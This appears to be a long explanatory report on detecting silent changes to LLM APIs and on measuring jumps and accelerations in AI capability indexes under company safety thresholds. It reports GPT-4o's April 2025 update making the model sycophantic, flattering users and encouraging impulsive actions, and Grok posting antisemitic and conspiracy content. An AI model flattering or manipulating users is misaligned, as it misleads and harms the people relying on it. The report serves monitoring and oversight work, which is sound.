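Some providers return *log-probabilities* with each token of an answer. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them as a fingerprint of the system.

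The tester sends a one-token prompt, the letter "x", and asks for a one-token reply along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because of the same rounding errors that can change a benchmark answer, so the tester repeats the request, say ten times, and averages each candidate token's log-probability. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester uses the lowest value in that list, since the true value can't be higher.

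Later, the tester collects ten more replies and compares the two sets of averages. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference across all *m* tokens:

*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₘ − *b*ₘ|) ÷ *m*,

where *a* and *b* are a token's average log-probability in the first and second set. In an invented example with three tokens, the averages are −0.40, −1.60 and −2.50 at first, and −0.46, −1.48 and −2.62 later. The differences are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.12, so *S* is 0.10.

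A *permutation test* then checks whether 0.10 is more than ordinary fluctuation. The tester randomly splits all 20 replies into two groups of ten and recalculates *S*. If nothing has changed, the real grouping should give an *S* similar to those from random splits. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give an *S* of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.008, which counts as a change at the 5% level. The test requires no assumption about how the fluctuations are distributed.

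To measure how well the method works, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, or 290 variants in all. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Some variants had between 1 and 512 steps of fine-tuning, while others had some weights deleted or random noise added. The researchers compared three methods by their AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher value when comparing an altered model with the original than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1:

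| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, because the 95% ranges for the two methods overlap widely. The method costs about a thousandth as much as even the cheaper alternative. These costs cover one sample of each prompt per hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours. The tester could take all ten at once for a few dollars a year.

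The method was especially sensitive to deleted weights, reliably detecting the loss of about 0.1% of them. The algebra questions reliably detected a loss only when it reached about 6%, and the third method only when it reached half. None of the methods was good at detecting small amounts of LoRA fine-tuning, which uses fewer computing resources than ordinary training and changes a model much less in the same number of steps.

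### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints across ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Monitoring time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, so the average rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

The researchers compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A test at the 5% level would have been useless because hourly monitoring over 42.8 endpoint-years means about 375,000 comparisons, and nearly 19,000 of them would have looked significant by chance. Frequent benchmark tests cause false alarms for the same reason.

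Because this rule is strict, most of the 37 alarms probably reflect real changes in the systems' output. But the rule misses small changes, including many that the method could detect in the laboratory, so the true rate of change may be higher. It also compares only neighbouring days, so it could miss a change that a provider introduces gradually over several weeks, unless the tester also compares each day with a fixed baseline.

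No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many of the alarms were false.

All but three of the changes affected models with openly available weights. Anyone can download those weights and keep them fixed, but a company that hosts such a model can change the precision or software it uses to serve it. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they watched for a total of 6.9 years.

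### What the detector can't tell

The method works only if providers return log-probabilities. The researchers could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and only 164 of them returned log-probabilities. Few of those 164 were closed models, and the closed ones were mainly xAI's and some of OpenAI's. Access can also disappear, as it did in September 2025, when OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there.

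*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without log-probabilities, using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always starts its reply to an ordinary prompt with the same token, and a small change to the model rarely alters it. But if two tokens are tied, even a tiny change can make one of them more likely than the other.

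To find such prompts, the tester sends many random inputs three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. The tester then checks from time to time whether the answers to those prompts still vary in the same way. The search found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints tried. In laboratory tests, the method was about as accurate as methods that use log-probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only the output.

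Both methods show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. On one endpoint in the earlier study, the reported tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the system split text into tokens. A hardware upgrade could trigger the same alarm as a new model. A company could also shorten its model's answers without affecting the first token, and the detector would miss a change that users noticed at once.

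Faults that affect only some requests are harder to find. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a bug that lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on affected requests lowers the average by only 3.2 points, which could easily go unnoticed in a 500-question test. About four of 24 hourly fingerprint samples would come from a faulty server, so a tester should look for clusters of unusual replies as well as changes in the average.

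### Using a cheap detector to trigger a full evaluation

A cheap detector and a full evaluation make up for each other's weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. The detector runs hourly or daily. If it raises an alarm, the tester repeats it to check that the change has lasted, then runs the full evaluation. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probabilities in a similar way, with alerts leading to more comprehensive investigations.

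The tester has to run a full evaluation at the start and keep every answer, because the old system may be gone by the time the detector raises an alarm. After an alarm, the tester can ask the same questions again and make a paired comparison with the old answers. If the results have changed, the tester uses the new ones as the baseline. The tester needs a new fingerprint even if the results haven't changed, or the detector will keep raising the alarm about the same harmless change.

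The benefit depends on how many important changes the detector catches. In this example, a full evaluation takes three days and always detects a change that matters. The detector takes one day to raise an alarm, so the full result arrives four days after the change. There are 0.86 changes a year, as in the monitoring study, and one false alarm. The tester also runs a full evaluation every quarter, whether or not there has been an alarm:

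| Schedule | Full evaluations a year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly evaluation only | 4 | 48.5 days |
| Weekly evaluation only | 52 | 6.5 days |
| Quarterly, plus a detector that catches 90% of changes | About 6 | 8.5 days |
| Quarterly, plus a detector that catches 50% of changes | About 5 | 26 days |

With the better detector, the tester learns of changes almost as quickly as with weekly evaluations, for about a ninth of the work. With the worse one, the average delay is four times as long as with weekly evaluations, because half of the changes are not found until the next quarterly evaluation. The quarterly evaluation is essential with either detector, because a change that the detector misses could otherwise go unnoticed indefinitely.

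The full evaluation should cover what users depend on. Chishti and colleagues propose that companies building on someone else's model write down what their product needs, such as a 95% pass rate on database code and output that is always formatted correctly. The companies would test each requirement separately, so that better coding couldn't hide worse formatting, and block any update that failed a test. Blocking works only if the provider lets customers stay on the old version. After a silent update, a customer can only adapt the product or switch to another model.

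In a small trial of this approach on Claude models, a function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers thought this suggested a silent change, but the evidence is weak because they saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. If an unchanged model succeeds four times out of five and the tester runs it three times a day, about a quarter of the time it will pass every run on one day and fail at least one on the next. A fingerprint test on both days would have helped check whether the model had changed.

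### What companies tell their users

Much of this monitoring would be unnecessary if companies announced their changes and let outsiders check which version they were using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) used public documents and ordinary access to score how far companies do this. They covered nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models from several developers. The nine developers averaged 44% of the available points, with Meta lowest at 22%.

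All nine companies put version numbers or dates in at least some model names, but only five documented a way to stay on an exact version. A general name often points to whichever version is current. For instance, "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, and a customer who never read DeepSeek's release notes would have seen only the same name. Only two companies published a central list of the current version behind each general name.

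Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it tested, and even then some results came from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one in the safety report. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

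Two of the hosting companies show that more openness is possible. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later check that a deployment is identical to the one they tested.

Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their scores don't show how often silent updates happen. One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence. A low score doesn't prove that a company keeps poor internal records.

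One proposal would replace vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers. A large shift in benchmark results or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour over a large set of prompts would require the company to update its documentation. Changes to components such as system prompts, safety filters, routing or tools would go into a public log within a fixed time.

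The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the company knows without running a test when it has edited a prompt. The other two need numerical thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall don't specify, and companies might tune their systems to the chosen tests. Under Abraham and Bucknall's plan, drift alone leads only to new documentation. It would be safer to require a short evaluation as well, since a company can't tell whether a system has crossed a capability threshold without testing for it.

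They also want legal protection for researchers who run benchmarks in the public interest. Cohere, which got the highest percentage score for transparency, explicitly bans benchmarking in its terms of use, and five of the other eight companies restrict competing uses in ways that might cover it. An outside monitor who followed the two-stage procedure could therefore break a company's rules by running the full evaluation.

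### GPT-4o in April 2025

Two companies have described changes to their chatbots in enough detail to compare the changes with a testing schedule. The first, OpenAI, updated GPT-4o in April 2025, when it was ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could tell that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore live for about five days, the last two in a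 milder form. VentureBeat (2025) reports that many users had complained before OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, so running them more often wouldn't have helped. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The company said afterwards that it would add a sycophancy evaluation.

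A change detector wouldn't have helped OpenAI either, since it knew it had changed the model. But outsiders could have detected the change by Friday or Saturday if they had fingerprinted ChatGPT daily, and they could have learned how it had changed by asking it a set of questions about bad ideas and risky plans.

### Grok in May and July 2025

The second company is xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time.

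Users noticed because Grok's replies were out of place. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a reply to a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI didn't explain it publicly until late the next day.

In the second incident, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced this to an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. It was active for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot.

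xAI's apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), described the cause of the posts as "independent of the underlying language model". But the model may also have contributed. Maginative quotes a 12 July post in which Elon Musk, xAI's owner, said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. Musk had also announced a significantly improved Grok on 4 July. Tests on only 1 July and 8 July couldn't have separated the effects of the two updates, whereas daily testing would have produced several results between them.

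Counting the May incident as six hours, the chances that a scheduled test would have fallen within each change are:

| Change | Duration | Hourly test | Daily test | Weekly test | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April | About 5 days | 100% | 100% | 71% | 17% |
| Grok, May | About 6 hours | 100% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Grok, July | 16 hours | 100% | 67% | 10% | 2% |

Daily tests would have been enough to catch the change in GPT-4o. Tests every 12 hours would certainly have caught Grok's July update, but perhaps only after most of the damage was done. To limit harm from changes like Grok's, a company would need to test hourly or, better still, test each new prompt before it goes live.

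These percentages assume that the test covers the right behaviour. A mathematics benchmark would not have revealed either problem. The May problem would have shown up in almost any set of everyday questions, because Grok brought up the subject whatever people asked. Finding the July problem might have required including extremist posts in the test, because the update made Grok more likely to echo them.

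The tests also have to run on the product that people use. xAI's developer service returned log-probabilities, but a fingerprint taken there could have stayed the same throughout the May incident, because the altered prompt belonged to the bot on X. Similarly, a change to ChatGPT might not appear in the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI sells to developers.

In all three cases, ordinary users noticed the problem within hours or days. Popular chatbots have so many users that somebody will quickly spot a change this bizarre. Scheduled monitoring is more valuable for subtle changes, such as the bugs that degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks, and for dangerous abilities that few users would look for or report.

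After the May incident, xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invited the public to review every change, according to IT-Online. Comparing two versions of a prompt is easier and more reliable than inferring a change from the model's answers. But it only reveals changes to the published prompts, and xAI blamed the July incident on instructions introduced by an update to other code. Outsiders would still have had to test Grok's replies on X to be sure of catching that change.

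## Reading jumps from a series of model releases

Companies announce new models, so outsiders don't have to detect them as they do silent updates. But companies choose the release dates, and most outsiders can measure progress only when a new model comes out. The apparent size of a jump therefore depends on which models one compares, how often one measures and which date one assigns to each model.

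### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only part of a long series of releases, because early models get almost nothing right and later ones get almost everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so that one can compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

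score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the *sigmoid* function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The steeper the slope, the faster scores rise around that point.

In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 3, and their difficulties are 1.0 and 2.5:

| Model | Capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
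|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6 | 86% | 6% |
| Second | 2.1 | 96% | 23% |
| Third | 2.6 | 99% | 57% |

Capability rises by the same amount each time. Someone who watched only the easy benchmark would think progress had almost stopped, while someone who watched only the hard one would think it had doubled in speed.

Only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

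The ECI simplifies by giving each model a single score. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A jump in one skill may therefore barely change a model's ECI score.

The score is also least certain when a model is new and unusually strong, because few benchmarks are hard enough for it. GPT-5.5 Pro, which held the record in mid-2026, has an estimated score of 161.3, with a confidence interval from 158.4 to 170.3. That interval covers about ten months of progress at the recent pace.

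### The same records by year and by quarter

Epoch AI tracks the models that have set a new record on the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

The series rises in steps because the best public score can't change until a company releases a better model. Weekly tests of the best public model would usually test the same model again. Companies may still have been making progress internally during a long flat stretch, such as GPT-4's year in the lead.

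The picture changes with the sampling interval. At the end of 2023 the record was 125.8, a year later it was 142.7, and at the end of 2025 it was 154.7. Someone who looked only at these three values would see one large year, with a gain of 16.9 points in 2024, followed by a gain of 12.0 in 2025. Here are the same records at the end of each quarter, with gains calculated before rounding:

| End of | Record holder | Score | Gain in the quarter |
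|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | 1.0 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.1 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.2 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | 2.2 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.1 to 150.0 | 2.2 to 5.1 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0 to 2.9 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 4.7 |

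The entry for o3-pro is a range because its score lies between the previous record, o3's 147.1 points, and the next one, set by GPT-5. Wherever it falls in that range, the two largest gains are in the third and fourth quarters of 2024.

The quarterly values still can't show whether those gains came as two jumps or as a six-month climb, but the release dates show two jumps in the public series. Only two models set records in the second half of 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini (12 September) and o1 (17 December), and those two days account for three quarters of the year's gain. The public series can't show what OpenAI's best internal model could do between the two dates.

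Some smaller steps may not be real. Epoch counts any increase as a new record, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by only 0.5 points, although each score's confidence interval was at least 9 points wide. The size of a step also depends on which model versions one includes. GPT-5.5 Pro beat the previous record by 3.4 points in April 2026. Without the Pro models, which use more computing power on each answer, the record would have risen by 2.3 points.

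Epoch also recalculates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift old scores slightly. Anyone who follows such a series should keep dated copies of the scores, or a revision could look like a change in capability.

### How far ahead o1-preview was

OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini. It scored slightly lower, but it was a full-sized model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous record holder, so comparing those two is fairer. It added 5.9 points after 84 days. AI Impacts' measure turns this into time by dividing the gain by the past pace and subtracting the 84 days. The answer depends heavily on the pace one chooses:

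| Models used to measure the pace | Points a year | o1-preview's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | About 19 months |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | About 6 months |
| o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 14 | About 2.3 months |

These are rough calculations from Epoch's scores, not Epoch's own estimates. The first row follows AI Impacts' method most closely, because it uses the records before the jump. On that measure, o1-preview was about 1.6 years ahead of trend, which is large for AI but far below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

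However, the first row depends on a very uncertain score. Epoch's interval for the March version of GPT-4 runs from 121.4 to 133.4, much wider than the 4.2-point gap between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The June version scored about 4 points lower. It never held the record, but starting from that version instead more than doubles the earlier pace and cuts the lead to about 6 months.

The last row uses information that nobody had in September 2024, but it is still useful because Epoch's fitted trends suggest that a faster pace began in 2024. If that pace had already begun, o1-preview was only slightly ahead of it, and most of the apparent jump was an early part of an acceleration. Someone writing a report that September could have given the 19-month figure and explained that only later releases would show whether the old pace would resume.

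### Why GPT-5 looked like a small step

GPT-5 seemed a smaller advance to many users in August 2025 than GPT-4 had in 2023, partly because they had already used the models in between. At least nine other models held the record between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 24.2 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, but only 2.9 points higher than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier.

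Ho and colleagues at Epoch and Google DeepMind get a similar result on their original scale. They put GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, o1 at 2.28, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The step from o3 to GPT-5 is about an eighth of the total gain since GPT-4. If neither OpenAI nor its rivals had released anything between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the whole gain would have arrived in one day.

What users noticed also depended on which model they had been using. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's earlier default, and GPT-5 scored about 21 points higher than the last version of it that Epoch had rated. A person who had never switched from the default would have experienced a change seven times as large as a person who had been using o3, because the two were testing the same series at different intervals.

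Comparing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is harder, because the public index doesn't cover models released before 2023. Epoch AI instead looked at gains on the benchmarks that mattered at each time and found dramatic improvements in both cases, though it accepts that no single measure covers the whole period. This is good evidence that GPT-5 was more than a minor advance on GPT-4, but it doesn't show that the second step was as large as the first.

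### A threshold of five times the usual pace

Some safety policies treat unusually fast progress as a danger in itself, because it might mean that AI systems are speeding up AI research. OpenAI's threshold refers to a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to two years of progress in one year, and Google's refers only to a substantial acceleration in progress.

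*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single test that all three companies could accept. A developer crosses the threshold if its models improve at least five times as fast as the baseline for three months or more. The OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds are more compatible than they appear, because a developer would end up a year ahead of its trend whether it made fifteen months of progress in three months or two years of progress in one year.

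To apply the test, one takes two of the developer's record models and calculates

pace = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between the two releases.

If the releases are less than three months apart, the comparison uses an earlier model instead. The baseline should come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the baseline included recent models, a steady acceleration would keep raising it, and the ratio might never reach five.

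Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview. Their baseline is 16.4 points a year, and they take 7 April 2026, when Anthropic published the model's system card, as its release date:

| Earlier model | Gain | Time between releases | Points a year | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 134 days | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 points | 61 days | 53.9 | 3.29 |

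Only the first comparison meets the three-month condition, and neither reaches five months. The figures are approximate because Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart of Anthropic's own index, whose values aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones. Their baseline joins only two models, Claude 3 Opus at 122 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 138.

If each reading could be off by one point, the multiple for the first comparison could be between 2.1 and 3.4. Anthropic later fitted a line through eight of its record models up to Opus 4.6 and got about 13.6 points a year. Using that rate as the baseline would raise the multiple to 3.2. None of these changes alters the conclusion, because five times the original baseline would require a gain of more than 20 points in three months.

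The test is slow to detect a real acceleration. Suppose a developer normally gains 16 points a year and releases a model every four months, and its pace rises fivefold halfway between two releases. The next release shows a gain only three times the baseline, because half of the period came before the change. The release after that, six months after the change, shows a gain five times the baseline. By then the developer has gained 40 points since the change, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Epoch's scale. Monthly tests of the developer's best internal model would have shown three full months at the new pace within four months of the change.

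The test also doesn't distinguish an acceleration from a single jump. If a developer's models gain an extra year's worth of progress between two releases three months apart, the developer crosses the threshold even if the old pace then resumes. Anterola and colleagues accept that the test doesn't show what caused the extra progress, but argue that unusually fast progress might justify more safety measures whatever the cause, since defences would have less time to adapt.

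### Anthropic's own analysis

Anthropic had already examined the same jump differently, using an index built from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fitted one straight line to its record models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

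The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint. A range this wide is unsurprising because the later line depends on so few models. With the latest breakpoint, it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview and the model just before it. The score for Mythos Preview was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of doubt.

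One of Anthropic's checks would be useful for any series of releases. Anthropic recalculated the index for each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at release. If many had, another apparent break would be weak evidence of a real change.

Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up before Mythos Preview, but that AI was not the cause. In interviews, staff who had worked on the main advances said AI had not helped much. Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, partly because research also needs compute. Outsiders can't check the interviews, and Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

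Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after publishing the system card, was only about one point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview had been nearly six points above it. The Opus 4.7 result is not good evidence that the pace had stayed the same, because Opus 4.7 was a weaker model than Mythos Preview and didn't set a record. Only later records could show whether the faster pace would last.

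### Which date to use

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February, 42 days before the date in the calculation above. It first ran a 24-hour review to check that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems.

Using the February date for Mythos Preview but the public date for Opus 4.5 shortens the time between them from 134 days to 92 and raises the multiple from 2.66 to 3.88. But if staff had also had Opus 4.5 for 42 days before its release, the time between the two models would still be 134 days and the multiple 2.66. The 3.88 therefore only illustrates the effect of mixing the two kinds of date.

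The error is far worse over short periods. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, 19 days before staff began to use Mythos Preview. Calculating the pace from those dates gives almost 11 times the baseline. The three-month condition is useful because it rules out this comparison.

Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use internal dates for every model, but expect that analysts will often have only public ones. This does little harm if the delay between internal use and release is constant, because every date then shifts by the same amount and every jump keeps its size. But if the delay grows from one month to three over a year, twelve months of internal progress take fourteen months to appear in public, and the pace looks 14% slower than it was.

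The size of a jump can also depend on whether a model is dated by its announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Epoch's record series uses the release date. If o3 was already as capable in December as it was in April, dating it by its announcement raises the record at the end of 2024 from 142.7 to 147.1. The gain for 2024 then grows from 16.9 points to 21.3, and the gain for 2025 falls from 12.0 to 7.6. With the release date, the yearly gain falls by 29% from 2024 to 2025, and with the announcement date it falls by almost two thirds.

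The right date for a model depends on the purpose. The date when staff began to use it suits questions about the pace of research or the risks inside a company. The date when users or criminals got access is better for questions about them, and the announcement date matters mainly to people who plan ahead. Ideally, a record series would list all three dates and use the same kind throughout.

### How release timing creates and hides jumps

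Developers can change the apparent size of a jump without changing their models. Suppose a developer that usually gains 16 points a year releases a model with 150 points on 1 January. It finishes model B, with 152 points, on 1 February, and model C, with 162 points, on 1 June. AI Impacts' measure, applied to C and the model released before it, gives these results:

| Release of B | Release of C | C's apparent lead over the trend |
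|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 1 June | 3.6 months |
| Never | 1 June | 4.0 months |
| 25 May | 1 June | 7.3 months |
| 1 February | 1 September | 0.5 months |

If the developer holds B back until a week before C, the apparent jump doubles, because 10 points then seem to arrive in seven days. B was 3.2 months behind the trend when it came out. Subtracting that lag from the apparent jump of 7.3 months corrects for the delay and leaves about 4 months, the same as if the developer had never released B. It is therefore safer to compare a new model with the whole earlier trend than with its predecessor alone.

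Readers can't use public data to correct for the delay to C in the last row. By September, C is almost exactly where the developer would have been at the old pace, so the series no longer shows the jump. Anyone who took this for steady progress would be wrong about what happened in June.

A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to time their releases. With the baseline from the Mythos calculation, a gain of 21 points in 92 days is 5.1 times the usual pace, which is above the threshold of five. Releasing the model two days later would bring the figure just below five. Anterola and colleagues recognise that companies could delay a release to stay under the threshold, and suggest that outside auditors may need to measure capabilities before models are released. A delay isn't evidence of this motive, since a company might also need time for safety tests or lack the computing power to serve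 a large model to the public.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Some models never enter the public series. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a few partners, for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Epoch's data for the index lists an early version of the model without a score. The most discussed jump of early 2026 is therefore missing from the index, although Epoch included the model in its separate cybersecurity index.

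The models that Anthropic did release improved at close to the usual rate. Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 points in early February, Opus 4.7 scored 156.3 in mid-April, Opus 4.8 scored 158.3 in late May, and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 on 9 June. That is a gain of 5.5 points in 124 days, or about 16 points a year. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff had been using a model well above the company's trend since February. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so one can't simply place Mythos Preview in the public series, but it seems clear that the public series gave no warning of it.

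A company may also shelve a model it had planned to release. The gap can look like a slowdown, and the next release may then look like a jump. Suppose a developer gains 4 points every three months and withholds one model. Users see no change for six months and then a gain of 8 points, which correctly doesn't count as a jump under AI Impacts' measure. But if the shelved model was a jump, the public sees that gain only when a later model comes out, and will probably wrongly date it to that release.

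Outsiders can still measure some effects of a model that is withheld from the public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the release of Mythos Preview, whose partners had been using it to find and fix such flaws.

Figures on disclosed flaws are a slow and imprecise substitute for a test. The June figures came about four months after Anthropic's staff got the model, partly because organisations need time to fix a flaw before they disclose it. Other models and a more determined search for flaws may also have contributed to those figures. A regulator who wants to learn of such a jump within weeks would need the developer's internal test results and the date on which staff first used each model, including models the developer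 decides not to release.

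## Testing whether the pace of progress has changed

When a model scores far above the trend, people who plan for AI lose some time, and they will lose more every year if the model marks a faster trend rather than a single jump. To tell which has happened, analysts usually compare the trend's slope before and after some date, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. They generally have to estimate this date, the *breakpoint*, from the same scores.

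### Fitting two joined lines

A single formula describes two lines that meet at the breakpoint:

score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *c*)

Here *t* is time, *a* is the starting score, *b* is the old slope, *c* is the breakpoint and *d* is the change in slope. The last term is zero until the breakpoint and then grows steadily, so the slope becomes *b* + *d* and the pace changes by a factor of (*b* + *d*)/*b*.

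For any given breakpoint, the method of least squares finds the values of *a*, *b* and *d* that make the total squared error as small as possible. The analyst tries many breakpoints and keeps the one with the smallest total. Suppose that seven quarterly tests give scores of 100, 105, 107, 112, 121, 127 and 136:

| Breakpoint | Points a quarter before | Points a quarter after | Ratio of slopes | Total squared error |
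|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one line) | 5.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 33.6 |
| Third test | 2.9 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Fourth test | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Fifth test | 4.9 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 14.0 |

The fourth test gives the best fit, which suggests that the pace doubled. But if the true breakpoint was one quarter earlier or later, the ratio of the new pace to the old would be 2.5 or 1.8. A report of a changed pace should therefore give a range for this ratio as well as the best estimate.

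Two trend lines always fit the scores at least as well as one, because they have more numbers to adjust. Analysts correct for this with measures such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which add a penalty for each extra number and favour the fit with the lower total. Even so, an analyst who searches many dates for a break tends to pick the one where chance variation in the scores looks most like a change. An analyst who expects a change on a particular date, such as the release date of a new kind of model, can make the test fairer by choosing that date before looking at the scores.

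### When a jump looks like an acceleration

Joined lines can't represent a sudden rise, so they turn a jump into a steeper slope. Suppose the seven scores are 100, 104, 108, 112, 124, 128 and 132. The model gains 4 points every quarter, except for an extra 8 points between the fourth and fifth tests. The joined lines fit best with a breakpoint at the third test and slopes of 4 and 6.4 points a quarter. An analyst who trusted this fit would report that progress became 1.6 times as fast at the third test, before the jump happened.

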